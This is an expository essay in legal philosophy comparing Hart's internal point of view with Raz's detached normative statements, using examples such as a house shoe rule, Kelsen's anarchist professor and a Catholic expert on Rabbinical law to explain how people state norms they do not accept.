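# Hart's internal point of view and Raz's detached normative statements as models of outsider understanding

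## How someone can state norms they do not accept

H. L. A. Hart (1907–1992), an English legal philosopher, introduced the internal point of view in *The Concept of Law* (1961) to describe how people who accept a rule think and talk about it. Joseph Raz (1939–2022), who built on Hart's work, developed the idea of the detached normative statement in the 1970s to describe how people can state what a rule requires without accepting it. Both were writing about law, but people also make detached statements about other rules that are not their own, such as the rules of someone else's house.

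### One sentence, three speakers

Three people might say "You must take off your shoes here" about the same house.

The host tells a guest that people ought to take off their shoes in her house, and she believes it. She leaves her own shoes on the rack, scolds her children when they forget, and feels embarrassed when she forgets.

A sociologist studying the household might write the same sentence in his notes, but it would be imprecise. He has found that the family demands this of visitors, so strictly he should write "They require it", which reports a fact. He could make the same kind of report whether he found a rule charming or monstrous, and someone could believe it and still have no view about what to do with her shoes.

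Suppose a man brings a friend to dinner at a house where guests must take off their shoes, a rule he thinks is silly. On the doorstep he tells her, "You must take off your shoes here." He isn't endorsing the rule, as the host does. But he doesn't seem to be describing the household's customs either, or at least not only that, because she wanted to know what to do and he told her.

A friend may tell a guest what a rule requires of her without believing that she ought to do it. This is puzzling because someone who says "you must" without believing it is usually lying, joking or playing a part. The friend is doing none of these, and his advice is just as good if the guest knows what he thinks of the rule.

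The friend may think she ought to comply, since even a silly rule can be worth following in somebody else's home, and in most real cases he would probably say so. But the puzzle remains when courtesy is not a reason to comply. Mullins (2018), in *Detachment and Deontic Language in Law*, describes a lawyer who tells her client that he has an obligation not to provide an abortion, though she thinks the laws against abortion are wicked. She states his legal duty correctly, but she need not believe that he has any moral reason to obey, and she may privately hope that he won't.

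The word "must" makes trouble of its own. Silk, in *What Normative Terms Mean and Why It Matters for Ethical Theory*, draws on a large body of linguistic work to argue that people nearly always use "must" in a way that presents them as endorsing the norms behind it, while "have to" leans the other way. One of Silk's tests is to follow the sentence with an insult. A speaker can say that Bert has to be home by a certain hour and go straight on to call Bert's parents stupid for it. With "must" in place of "has to", the same remark jars. By that test the friend would do better to say "You have to take off your shoes here", and if he sticks with "must" he may need to roll his eyes. (Silk allows for exceptions, and notes that an added "legally" makes the neutral reading easier, which helps the lawyer.)

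Choosing a different verb may not solve the friend's problem. Silk reads the "have to" cases as simply reporting what the norms require, which makes the friend somewhat more like the sociologist. But the friend was also trying to guide someone, and "must" is better suited to that. Ninan (2005), in *Two Puzzles About Deontic Necessity*, observes that "Sam must go to confession, but he's not going to" sounds wrong, while the same sentence with "should" sounds fine. Ninan's preferred explanation is that a plain "must" sentence has the force of an imperative. The speaker is trying to get something done, and it is odd to do that while announcing that it won't happen. "They require it, but you're not going to do it" is not odd. If both accounts are right, neither verb fully suits the friend, who wants to direct the guest without suggesting that he approves of the rule. "Must" directs the guest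 but suggests approval, while "have to" leaves his approval out but sounds more like a report.

### Norms, normative statements and acceptance

A *norm* is a rule or standard for what people must, may or ought to do, such as the shoe rule or a ban on parking outside a fire station. Some philosophers, including Mullins, reserve the word for standards that give people genuine reasons to act. Mullins uses "rules" for standards that a group merely recognises. The wider use of "norm" is more convenient for the friend's case, because he and the host can then agree that the household has a norm while disagreeing about whether anyone has a reason to follow it.

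A *normative statement* is a statement of what someone ought to do, or has a duty or a right to do. "You must take off your shoes" is normative, whereas "They require it" only reports what people do or believe. Stating a norm also differs from making one. Carpentier, in *Legal Statements* (2023), distinguishes utterances by which an authority tries to create norms, such as a legislature's enactments, from statements about those norms and what follows from them. The host made a rule when she announced that there would be no more shoes in the house. At the door tonight she is only applying it. The friend can apply it too, but he has no power to make or repeal it.

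"Normative" has a weak and a strong sense, and much of the argument about people like the friend depends on which is meant. In the weak sense, a statement is normative if it sets up a way of being correct by some set of rules, as moving a bishop diagonally is correct by the rules of chess. In the strong sense, a normative statement has to give somebody a real reason to act. The friend's sentence is clearly normative in the weak sense. Whether it is normative in the strong sense is much less clear, because he thinks the rule gives the guest no reason at all. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017), which tries to analyse this kind of speech, deliberately adopts the weak sense to leave that question open. This is a sensible precaution, but it postpones the hard part. Showing that the friend can use the language of reasons without believing that the reasons exist would be more interesting than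 showing that he can say what is correct by the household's rules.

*Acceptance* is Hart's term for treating a rule as a standard for one's own conduct and other people's, whatever the motive. The host accepts the shoe rule because she follows it, expects others to follow it, and thinks criticism is in order when they don't. Her motive might be religion, clean carpets, or her mother's example. A visitor who takes off his shoes only to avoid a scene, and doesn't care what the next visitor does, complies with the rule but does not accept it. Accepting a rule also seems to differ from thinking it a good one, since people keep up plenty of standards out of habit.

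### Why legal positivists need an answer

The friend's puzzle bears on *legal positivism*, the view that what the law is depends on social facts and not on its moral merit. Whether it is illegal to park on a certain street depends on what the council enacted, and parking there stays illegal even if the ban is idiotic. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin wrote, "The existence of law is one thing; its merit and demerit another." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* gives an example from ancient Athens. A historian can know that Athenian law included ostracism, the banishment of a citizen, without knowing whether the practice was justified, because she may know too little about its effects or about the society that used it.

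A positivist who says "this is your legal duty" is not telling you to obey or saying what you should do all things considered. Austin and his predecessor Jeremy Bentham both thought disobedience was sometimes fully justified, and Raz denied that people have even a provisional general duty to obey the law of a just state.

But "duty" is an awkward word for someone in that position. Lawyers, unlike the sociologist, usually tell clients what they must do, may do and are entitled to. Silk's *Normativity in Language and Law* describes a tension between two plausible claims. The first is that the point of law is to guide what people do, which makes statements of law a standard case of normative talk. The second is that law rests on social facts, such as enactments and rulings, so a scholar should be able to describe a law without endorsing it. It is then unclear how facts about a legislature alone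 can make statements that direct people true and, if they do, where the direction comes from.

Sophocles' *Antigone* sharpens the problem. King Creon forbids anyone to bury Polynices, whose sister Antigone believes she must bury him. According to positivists, Creon's power and his decree are enough to give Antigone a legal obligation not to bury her brother. If "obligation" has its full moral meaning in that claim, and anyone who makes the claim endorses that meaning, then the positivist has drawn a conclusion about what Antigone ought to do from premises about what Creon did. David Hume famously denied that anyone can validly derive an "ought" from an "is". Wodak (2018), in *What Does 'Legal Obligation' Mean?*, uses Antigone's case to compare theories of the word "obligation", and one reason Wodak gives for caring about the result is that positivists have relied on such theories to avoid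 violating Hume's principle.

One answer is to treat the lawyer's statements as factual, like a sociologist's. This was roughly the view of Bentham and Austin, who held that talk of legal duty reduces entirely to factual talk about commands, power and obedience. Few people defend this reduction now, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why. People speak of legal obligations where no sanction is likely, and even where the law provides for none, as with the duty of courts to apply the law. They also treat the obligation as the reason for imposing a sanction, which it could hardly be if it were only the prospect of that sanction.

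People who do not endorse a law must still be able to state the duties it imposes. Otherwise, the lawyer in Mullins's example could not advise her client, and nobody could say that Antigone was legally bound without siding with Creon. Positivists hold that anyone can find out what the law is without judging its merits, so they should also accept that anyone can state it, in the ordinary vocabulary of duties and rights, without approving of it. Mullins points out that many natural law theorists, who see a deeper connection between law and morality, also accept that a particular rule can be legally valid and bad, so they too need to explain how its critics can state it.

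Some philosophers doubt that anyone can state a legal norm without endorsing it. Mullins counts Alf Ross and Riccardo Guastini among them, and reads Ronald Dworkin, positivism's best-known critic, in a similar way. For these writers, someone who claims only to describe a legal rule is interpreting it, and the interpretation has prescriptive force whether or not the speaker wants it to. Mullins replies that neutral uses of "ought" and "must" are common outside the law, so anyone who rules them out inside it needs to explain why law is the exception. That reply seems right but incomplete. The friend on the doorstep supports it, but the shoe rule is short and nobody disputes what it covers. Lawyers often disagree about what a statute requires, and Dworkin claimed that they cannot settle such disagreements without moral argument. A neutral way of speaking that works for easy rules might therefore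 fail for hard ones.

### When the word itself carries a judgement

"Must" and "ought" have very little descriptive content, so an outsider can easily use them to state norms without accepting those norms. Other evaluative words are harder to use this way. A *thin concept*, such as good, right or ought, evaluates with little description. A *thick concept*, such as cruelty or courage, both describes and evaluates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses selfishness to show the difference. To call an act selfish is normally to criticize the person who did it, but the word applies only if she put herself ahead of others to some marked degree. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" for such concepts in 1985.

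Suppose the host tells the guest that keeping her shoes on would be disrespectful. The friend could pass that on, but "It would be disrespectful to keep them on" sounds much more like his own opinion than "You have to take them off" did. Someone who rejects the sexual morality behind "chaste" and "lewd" may even refuse to call anything lewd, or may do so only in a tone that marks the word as someone else's. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether an outsider can use such words properly without sharing the values behind them, and solving the friend's puzzle about "must" will not automatically settle that dispute.

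### Meaning, understanding and commitment

The question "How can the friend say that?" can be understood in several ways. One is as a question about whether the host and the friend mean the same thing. A reason to think they do is that if the friend had told the guest she could keep her shoes on, the host would have contradicted him, and people normally have to be talking about the same thing to contradict each other. A reason to think they don't is that the friend can add "as far as they're concerned" without taking anything back, while it would be strange for the host to add this. The same disagreement appears in the philosophy of law, where Hart came to hold that words like "duty" differ in meaning between law and morals, and Raz held that they do not.

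Another question is *what the speaker must understand*. The friend needs to know almost nothing to say his sentence at the front door, and could have learned it by heart. But the guest may ask whether the rule covers the new, unworn slippers in her bag. They are probably fine if the family is worried about dirt, but probably not if bare feet are a mark of respect for the house. To answer her, the friend needs some understanding of why the family cares. Whether he could have that understanding while finding the whole practice silly is a further question.

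The last is about what the speaker is committed to, meaning what other people can fairly hold against him afterwards. If the host walks across her own carpet in muddy boots the next morning, the guest can call her a hypocrite, but she couldn't say that of the friend if he did the same. She can still hold it against him that he misled her if the family has no such rule. A host who has secretly stopped believing in the rule but goes on enforcing it is insincere, because she speaks as an adherent, whereas the friend never pretended to endorse the rule. Carpentier observes that this sort of insincerity does not turn a committed statement, one in which the speaker endorses the norm, into a detached one.

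Mullins thinks Raz is hard to interpret partly because his account mixes three issues: what words like "ought" mean, how speakers use them, and which attitudes we should attribute to the speakers. The first two bear on meaning and the third on commitment. Understanding is not on the list, perhaps because nobody doubts that a lawyer understands the law she disapproves of. Outside law, whether the speaker understands the norm is often the main worry. A four-year-old in the household may be as committed to the shoe rule as anyone in the family, and shout at visitors who break it, without knowing what it is for. After a year of fieldwork, the sociologist may be able to predict whether the family will allow slippers better than the family can, but still not follow the rule in his own home.

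## Hart's internal and external points of view (1961)

### Duty as the prospect of punishment

For Bentham and Austin, roughly, a man has a legal duty to pay his taxes if someone is likely to make him suffer for not paying. In an 1897 lecture, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes similarly recommended looking at the law as a "bad man" would. The bad man wants to know what the courts will do to him and has no interest in doing right. When his lawyer says "You have a duty to repay the loan", the statement is useful to him only as a prediction that a court will take the money if he doesn't repay it.

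Hart grouped the three together in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, as people who treated statements of duty as predictions. He understood the appeal of this view, because predictions are about ordinary observable events, and some theorists thought the only alternative was to believe that duties were invisible objects existing above the facts. But three years earlier, in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he had defended Holmes and others for separating what the law is from what it ought to be.

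Hart's best-known example against the predictive view is a gunman who tells a man to hand over his money and threatens to shoot him if he doesn't. If the man pays, we would say that he was obliged to, but not that he had an obligation to. "He was obliged to" is mainly about his beliefs and motives: he expected serious harm and paid to avoid it. We wouldn't say it if the gunman had only threatened to pinch him. "He had an obligation to" doesn't depend on such beliefs or motives. Someone can have an obligation to report for military service even if he is sure he will never be caught, and whether or not he reports. An editorial note in the book's third edition calls Hart's point about English usage "open to doubt", but the distinction he was drawing would hold even if it were worded differently.

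Austin could reply that duty depends on the real chance of punishment, not on anyone's fear of it. Hart answered that a draft dodger who has safely bribed the court still had a duty to serve. More importantly, he thought, predictions leave out people's reason for punishing, which is the breach itself. This is clearest with judges. In the next chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart pointed out that a judge who says a statute is valid is giving part of the reason for her decision, not predicting what she and other officials will do. A judge who thought like Holmes's bad man would have to decide the case by predicting her own decision.

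### Habits and rules

Hart thought the predictive theorists went wrong at the start by trying to build law out of orders, threats and habits of obedience, which cannot together produce a rule. In an earlier chapter, *Sovereign and Subject*, he showed how a rule differs from a habit by comparing a group whose members go to the cinema on Saturday nights with one in which men take off their hats in church.

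Someone who only counted how many people follow each pattern could find the two equally regular. But nobody minds if one of the cinema-goers stays at home, while a man who keeps his hat on in church can expect a disapproving look or a quiet word. The churchgoers also think he has given them good reason to criticize him, and he usually agrees once he notices his hat is on. At least some of them see taking off one's hat as a standard for everyone in the building, whereas the cinema-goers needn't have any view about what the others do on Saturdays, or even know about it.

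Hart called this way of seeing a pattern, as a standard for the whole group, the internal aspect of rules. A chess player, for example, moves the queen in certain ways and also "has views" about how everybody should move it. Hart called this a "critical reflective attitude" and insisted that it isn't a feeling. A hardened swindler who makes off without paying the rent may feel no pressure to pay, yet he had an obligation to do so. People can also accept a rule without any sense of compulsion. The attitude shows in how they talk and behave. They criticise others and themselves, demand compliance, and admit that other people's criticisms and demands are fair, using words like "ought", "must", "right" and "wrong". A group can have a rule even if a minority breaks it and refuses to treat it as a standard. Hart thought it no more useful to ask exactly how many must accept the rule than to ask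 how many hairs a bald man may have.

Philosophers call this the practice theory of rules. Jeffrey Kaplan defends it in *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (2021). As Kaplan states it, a population has a rule requiring some act if enough of its members regularly do the act and enough of them take the internal point of view toward that pattern. Nothing else is necessary, so the rule doesn't have to be a good one.

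Hart used an imaginary king, Rex, to show that law needs rules of this sort. Rex's subjects have obeyed him for so long that obedience has become a habit, which on Austin's theory is enough to make his orders law. Then Rex dies, and his son Rex II issues an order. Nobody has a habit of obeying Rex II yet, so on Austin's theory his order isn't law until one develops. Real monarchies don't usually have such gaps. Rex II can have the right to make law from the moment his father dies, before anyone has obeyed him. He can get that right from a rule, already accepted in his father's lifetime, that the eldest son succeeds, but not from his subjects' habit of obeying his father.

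### Watching a traffic light

An outside observer can easily miss the internal aspect of a rule. Hart imagined someone who has watched a traffic light on a busy street for some time and says only that when the light turns red, the traffic will probably stop. He treats a red light as a sign that cars will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain. He can add similar facts, such as that drivers who don't stop tend to be honked at or approached by police, and he may learn to predict such things well enough to live in the town without getting into trouble. But Hart argued that he can't describe the town as having a rule about red lights, or its drivers as having a duty to stop, because he has left out how the drivers see their own behaviour. They take the red light as a signal to stop, and so as a reason for stopping.

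A more curious observer might report that the drivers accept a rule requiring them to stop at red and think it justifies the fines. She doesn't accept the rule herself, but she has to understand what accepting a rule is to report that they do. In his posthumous *Postscript*, Hart said that such an observer must in a limited sense be able to put herself in an insider's place.

A mother teaching her son to drive says, "You must stop, it's red." She is applying a rule to him, not predicting what he will do, so if he drives through the light she won't conclude that she was mistaken.

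Hart called the position of someone who accepts a group's rules as guides to conduct the internal point of view. He called the position of an observer who does not accept the rules external. Such an observer may report that members of the group accept the rules, or may record only regularities in their behavior, a position Hart called "extreme".

Some drivers, like Holmes's bad man, stop at red lights only because of the fines. Hart thought such people needed phrases like "I was obliged to do it" and "You will probably suffer for it if…", but not "I had an obligation". He granted that talk of predictions nearly captures the part rules play in their lives, but he objected that a theorist who reduces duty to prediction describes everybody as if they lived that way.

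Many readers have taken Hart's "internal" to mean "insider's", but the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro suggests in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006) that "internalized" is closer to what Hart meant. He finds the "insider's" reading in several prominent colleagues and argues that it would make nonsense of Hart's case against Holmes. Holmes ignored the people who accept the rules, but he did not ignore the insider's perspective, because his bad man lives under the law and takes a keen interest in it.

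"External", on the other hand, covers people who have little in common. The bad man has to decide what to do about the rule, and does so without accepting it. The observers only want to describe the town or predict what happens there. The observer who describes how the drivers see things is as external, in Hart's sense, as the one who counts cars. Shapiro groups Hart himself with the observer who describes the drivers' view. As a theorist, Hart was describing acceptance without asking his readers to accept anything.

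### "It is the law that…"

The practice theory doesn't apply directly to most laws, because a statute can require something nobody has ever done and can be law before anyone has had occasion to follow it. Hart therefore applied the theory to one special rule and used that rule to account for the rest.

Suppose a by-law of the Oxfordshire County Council is valid because the council made it under powers that a minister conferred by an order. The order is valid because a statute gave the minister power to make it, and the statute is valid because the Queen in Parliament enacted it. No further legal rule makes it valid to treat what the Queen in Parliament enacts as law. English courts and officials just treat it as law and regard doing so as correct. Hart called the ultimate rule they follow the *rule of recognition*. He compared asking whether this rule is valid to asking whether the standard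 metre bar in Paris, which people used to test all other measurements in metres, was itself a metre long.

People seldom state the rule of recognition when they use it, much as an umpire calls "Out" without reciting the rules of cricket. Hart called a statement such as "It is the law that cyclists must carry lights" an *internal statement*, because it is the natural language of a person who accepts the rule of recognition and is applying it. He contrasted it with an *external statement*, such as "In England they recognize as law whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts," which reports that other people accept the rule. An observer who rejects the rule can sincerely make an external statement.

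An internal statement normally presupposes that people generally obey the system, but Hart denied that this presupposition is part of the statement's meaning. Similarly, an umpire who calls "Out" presupposes that the players will take the usual steps, but isn't announcing that they will.

In a large modern state, many citizens have only a vague idea of what makes something law. They know that officials may arrest them for certain things, and they mostly avoid doing those things, perhaps from fear or inertia. Hart thought a legal system exists if people generally obey the valid rules, whatever their reasons, and officials accept the rule of recognition, along with the rules for changing the law and deciding cases, as common standards for their work.

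Officials can't merely obey, because the rule of recognition exists only as a practice, and a practice amounts to a rule only if the participants treat it as a standard for one another. Suppose each judge applied Acts of Parliament as a personal policy and saw nothing wrong when a colleague ignored them. Eventually two courts would give someone contrary orders, and there would be no common standard by which either was mistaken. Because Hart required only officials to accept the rules, he allowed that in an extreme case everyone else might simply follow like sheep. He wrote that the sheep might end up in the slaughterhouse, but that the society would still have a legal system.

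### Accepting a rule without approving of it

Hart denied that officials must morally approve of a legal system to accept it. He said that people may accept a system out of long-term self-interest, concern for others, unreflecting inherited habit, or a wish to do as others do. They may even go on accepting it after examining their consciences and concluding that morally they ought not to.

Shapiro adds a judge who applies the law only to collect a salary. Both she and the bad man act from self-interest, but he uses the rule only to predict trouble for himself, while she uses it to assess what other people have done and treats its breach as grounds for deciding against them. Shapiro describes acceptance as a commitment to conform to the rule, criticise people who don't, refrain from criticising others for doing so, and express the criticism in words like "ought" and "wrong". Someone can take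 on that commitment for any reason.

On Shapiro's reading, Hart wanted to explain how legal talk and thought make sense to the people who engage in them. Philosophers have also credited Hart with trying to explain how law gives people genuine reasons to act, an ambition Shapiro thinks he never had. That explanation would fail because, as Jules Coleman and Brian Leiter pointed out in a remark Shapiro quotes, a rule can't get its authority from the mere fact that people treat it as having authority. Shapiro observes that hardly anyone thinks "I should have said 'um' more often today", because people don't hold themselves to their habits. They do hold themselves and others to the law, which would be incoherent if all they had was a habit of obeying someone. Shapiro also thinks Hart used acceptance to explain what internal statements mean, by treating them as expressions of the speaker's attitude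 and not as descriptions of special legal facts. Later philosophers developed and disputed this reading.

### What kind of attitude acceptance is

Hart said more about how people show the attitude than about what it is. Pettit (2018), in *Social Norms and the Internal Point of View*, complains that Hart never properly developed the idea. Leiter's philosophy blog, Leiter Reports (2022), attributes this to an assumption Hart shared with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, that identifying the behaviour that manifests such an attitude is enough to attribute it to someone. On that view, people take the internal point of view if they say that judges must use certain tests of validity and criticise judges for using others.

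Kaplan (2017), in *Attitude and the Normativity of Law*, tries to specify the attitude involved in Hart's internal point of view, using the example of eating cereal. Most people eat cereal with milk and a spoon. Someone who pours orange juice on it is unusual, but someone who scoops it up by hand has done something wrong by the standards of table manners. We take the internal point of view when we treat the pattern of using a spoon as a standard for judging how particular people eat, and we can do this without judging the pattern itself. According to Kaplan, to accept a rule is to treat it as a source of reasons, and a person can do this without ever having asked whether there are good reasons for having the rule.

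Kaplan uses the distinction to answer a criticism by Richard Holton, who took Hart to mean that people who accept the law believe there are good reasons for accepting it. On that reading, Hart's list of motives looks like a mistake, because an unreflecting attitude may explain why someone accepts the law, but nobody would offer it as a justification. Holton concluded that Hart had confused explaining with justifying, and that accepting the law takes a moral belief after all. Kaplan replies that Hart never required a belief in reasons for the rule. For boxing to exist, enough boxers have to treat kicking as forbidden, but they needn't think there are moral reasons for the sport to be boxing and not kickboxing. This is convincing for boxing, but judges send people to prison, and it is harder to believe that they can do so for years without some view about whether the rules justify it. Kaplan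 claims only that a single account of games and law has some initial plausibility, and doesn't try to prove it.

Kaplan's reading also deals with an obvious worry about the practice theory, that it would count regular conduct plus criticism as a rule. Good chess players usually castle early and scold beginners who don't, yet no rule of chess requires it. On Kaplan's account, these players haven't taken the internal point of view toward the pattern, because they don't treat it as the source of their reason to castle. They scold the beginner because his king is exposed, and would do so even if hardly anyone castled early.

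Kaplan (2022), in *The Internal Point of View*, argues that after decades of debate about which statements express the internal point of view and how Hart should have conceived of it, philosophers still lacked an adequate account of the attitude itself. He offers one meant to let the attitude do everything Hart's followers need it to do. In his view, the attitude doesn't have to create genuine reasons, because law is normative only in the weak sense that boxing and table manners are. An attitude can explain that kind of normativity, and a mere habit can't. Understood this way, Hart's theory doesn't explain why the law really binds us.

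### Outsiders who use the insiders' sentences

The friend on the doorstep is hard to classify using Hart's distinction. He doesn't accept the shoe rule, so his attitude resembles that of the observer who reports that the drivers accept a rule about red lights, but he talks about the rule as the host does.

Hart can better explain the case of Mullins's lawyer, who advises her client of his obligation under an abortion law she thinks wicked. An internal statement of law expresses acceptance of the rule of recognition, not approval of each statute that passes its tests. As a working lawyer, she may well accept that whatever the legislature validly enacts is law, and Hart allows her to accept it for the sake of her fees. If so, her advice is an ordinary internal statement. A lawyer in Paris who advises on English contracts is harder for Hart to explain. She may have no commitment to the English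 rule of recognition, yet she tells her client "You must give notice in writing", not "The English recognise a rule about notice."

Even the bad man may need a lawyer who can reason in the insiders' terms. If his case raises a new point, there are no past rulings from which to predict the result. His lawyer has to work out what the rules require, much as a judge would, and only then guess that the court will agree. The lawyer can do this even if neither of them accepts the rules.

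Hart came closest to this kind of speech in a remark about dead legal systems. He said it is usually pointless to discuss what is valid under a system that nobody obeys any more, but he gave two exceptions. A White Russian exile may go on claiming property under the law of the Tsars. And a vivid way to teach Roman law is to speak as if the system were still in force, arguing about which rules are valid and solving problems in its terms. The exile accepts the old rules, so his statements are internal, even if they are futile. The teacher lives under a different legal system and presumably doesn't accept the Roman rules. Yet she says "must" and "valid" and corrects students who get the law wrong, which is much of the behaviour by which Hart identified acceptance.

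Hart used the example of a Roman law teacher to show that stating a legal system's rules can have a point even when the system is dead. He didn't say what she is doing when she states rules she doesn't accept. Internal statements would express an acceptance she doesn't have, while external ones would report what the Romans accepted, which isn't how she or her students would describe solving a problem in Roman law. Hart wrote only that internal statements are "naturally" the language of people who accept the rules, which leaves room for other speakers without describing them. Raz later put such speakers' statements in a separate category, detached normative statements.

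## Raz's detached normative statements (1974 to 1979)

Hans Kelsen (1881–1973), an Austrian jurist, had already considered a version of the Roman law teacher's problem. For years he had used an anarchist as his example of someone who doesn't see law as law. The anarchist sees a tax demand as a letter from people who can harm him, not as something he ought to pay. In a footnote to the second edition of *Pure Theory of Law* (1960), Kelsen withdrew the example as misleading, because an anarchist who was a professor of law could describe the law as a system of valid norms without approving of it. He added that jurists who disapproved of capitalism had written many of the textbooks on the law of capitalist states, and had described legal duties and rights in them just as other jurists did.

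This is plainly true of professors, but it was awkward for Kelsen to say because he held that a norm is valid only if people ought to do what it prescribes. An anarchist who calls the tax law valid therefore seems to say that people ought to pay their taxes, which anarchists deny.

### The basic norm

Hart traced the validity of an Oxfordshire by-law up to the Queen in Parliament, and from there to the practice of officials. Kelsen traced validity back through the constitution, and any earlier constitution that authorised it, to a first constitution that no earlier law authorised.

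Every link in the chain is also an event in which somebody voted, signed or printed something. Kelsen thought, as Hume did, that no number of such facts can show what anyone ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law*, he concluded that getting an "ought" from these events requires another "ought" in the background, which has to be presupposed because the chain of actual laws runs out. Kelsen called this presupposition the *basic norm*. It is roughly the norm that people ought to behave as the first constitution prescribes.

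The basic norm serves some of the same purposes as Hart's rule of recognition, but Hart's rule exists as a practice, which an observer can find by watching judges and officials. People presuppose the basic norm when they treat what the constitution's framers did as having created duties, which the anarchist in Kelsen's original example doesn't do. The norm isn't a practice, and no legislature enacted it.

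The anarchist professor apparently does presuppose it, at least when doing legal scholarship. Kelsen explained this by saying that legal scholars use "ought" in a descriptive sense. As Carpentier explains, Kelsen distinguished the norms that authorities issue from the statements that scholars make about them. A scholar's statement can be true or false and creates no duties, but it still describes an "ought", not merely the fact that a legislature met and voted.

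Many of Kelsen's readers found this baffling. One of them, Martin Golding, suggested that the scholar only mentions the word "ought", as if in quotation marks, to explain what the words of a statute mean. Hart put this reading to Kelsen on a visit to Berkeley, and Kelsen rejected it because he didn't think legal scholars were talking about words. Hart then compared the scholar to an interpreter in a prisoner-of-war camp. A German officer shouts "Stehen Sie auf!" at some English-speaking prisoners, and the interpreter tells them, "Stand up!" The interpreter uses the words and doesn't just quote them, but he isn't giving the order.

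The interpreter is much like the friend on the doorstep, who passes on a "must" that isn't his. But the Argentine philosopher Eugenio Bulygin objected that people don't translate a sentence in order to describe it, and Kelsen's scholars were describing the law. Another difference is that the interpreter repeats what the officer has just said, whereas a scholar often has to work out what the law requires in a case no legislator thought about.

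### Adopting a point of view professionally

Raz took up the problem in *Kelsen's Theory of the Basic Norm* (1974), where he distinguished two ideas of what a norm is, which he called social and justified normativity. Under social normativity, a group has a norm if its members treat something as a standard, as Hart's churchgoers treat taking off their hats. Under justified normativity, a norm exists only if people really ought to do what it prescribes. Hart worked with social normativity and Kelsen with justified normativity.

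Someone who thinks of norms as Hart did can explain the professor's position fairly easily. Carpentier points out that if "valid" only means that a rule belongs to a certain legal system, anyone can call a rule valid without showing any commitment to it, and no special category of statement is needed. This works well for the word "valid" but less well when a solicitor tells a client "You must pay by Friday", since she doesn't seem to be telling him which system a rule belongs to. The problem is harder for someone who thinks of norms as Kelsen did, because he can't describe a norm at all without saying what people ought to do.

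To solve this problem, Raz imagined a person for whom all of the law is justified. Landay (2023), in *Why There is No Problem of Normative Legal Language*, quotes Raz's fullest description of this "legal man", from the second edition (1980) of his first book, *The Concept of a Legal System*. The legal man's moral beliefs are identical to the law. He also knows all the facts, reasons perfectly, and has worked out everything that follows from the system's ultimate rules. He presupposes the basic norm by believing it.

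The anarchist professor isn't like this, but he can adopt the legal man's point of view for his job and say from there what people ought to do. On Raz's reading, the professor presupposes the basic norm by reasoning from it, without believing it. Raz called his account a reconstruction of Kelsen, and both Carpentier and Mullins cite scholars who doubt that Kelsen would have recognised it. Even if those scholars are right, the idea of adopting a point of view without sharing it doesn't depend on whether Kelsen held it.

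### The Catholic expert

Raz applied the idea outside law in *Legal Validity*, an essay he included in *The Authority of Law* (1979). He imagined an Orthodox Jew who doesn't know much about the law of his own religion and asks a Catholic friend, an expert in Rabbinical law, "What should I do?" He clearly means what he should do according to his religion, not hers. When she answers, both know that she isn't telling him what she thinks he really ought to do. In Raz's words, she is "simply stating how things are from the Jewish Orthodox point of view".

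Raz didn't specify the man's question, but it might have been whether he may open an umbrella on the Sabbath. Orthodox authorities generally forbid this because they liken it to putting up a tent. The expert tells him, "You mustn't open it," although she herself believes God doesn't object, and he keeps it closed in the rain.

Raz may have been drawing on his schooldays. Finnis (2025) reports in *Joseph Raz* that Raz grew up in Haifa in an entirely irreligious family, and that a school friend remembered his lawyer-like brilliance in Talmudic studies.

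The expert makes a *detached statement*, a normative statement made from a point of view, or on the basis of assumptions, that the speaker need not share. Raz contrasted it with a *committed statement*, whose speaker endorses the norm, as the man's rabbi would if he gave the same answer. Landay observes that a lawyer can make a detached statement even about a law she thinks perfectly just, provided that her statement doesn't convey her acceptance of it. A devout rabbi could presumably write an encyclopedia article on the Sabbath in the same way.

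Raz thought legal professionals ordinarily talk about law this way. The Paris lawyer who advises on English contracts can say "You must give notice in writing" without any commitment to English law. The Roman law teacher can correct a student's answer from the point of view of someone who accepts the Roman rules, and the anarchist professor can write his textbook the same way. Even Holmes's bad man, who Hart thought had no use for such language, can say "I have a duty to repay the loan" and mean it from the law's point of view while planning to leave the country.

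In *Practical Reason and Norms*, first published in 1975, Raz (1999) used a more everyday example, which McBride quotes. Raz goes to a dinner party with a vegetarian friend and says, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." Raz isn't a vegetarian and doesn't believe that the meat is a reason against eating the dish. So he doesn't believe that his friend has a reason to avoid it, and he isn't stating that there is one. He is telling his friend what he ought to do from a vegetarian's point of view. A fellow vegetarian could use the same sentence to say what ought to be done, without limiting the claim to that point of view.

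Raz may be too quick to say that the friend has no reason, but his point does not depend on it. A man who has built his life around not eating meat surely has some reason not to start by accident, whatever the merits of vegetarianism. Even so, "You should not eat this dish" would not be a remark about the value of sticking to one's principles.

The Orthodox Jew knows the facts about the umbrella and needs someone to tell him the rule, whereas the vegetarian needs only the facts about the dish. Clients often need both kinds of help from a lawyer, who may have to find out what happened before she can say what the law requires.

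### Statements about other people's beliefs

The most natural suspicion is that the Catholic expert's "You mustn't open it" is short for a sociological remark, "Orthodox Jews believe that one mustn't open it." She could have made that remark with no more commitment than the sociologist who studied the shoe rule.

Raz replied that perhaps nobody holds the belief in question. The friend might ask about an obscure point of Rabbinical law that no rabbi has ever considered, or about a gadget that came onto the market last week. If the expert reasons well, the answer she gives him is correct from the Orthodox point of view, even though no Orthodox Jew has yet believed it. The dinner party is an even simpler case. Before Raz speaks, the vegetarian has no belief that he shouldn't eat this particular dish, which is why he is reaching for it.

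People can also be wrong about their own rules. If everyone in the man's congregation has misread an authority and thinks that a certain umbrella is permitted, a report of that belief will be true, but "You may open it", said from the point of view of Rabbinical law, may still be false.

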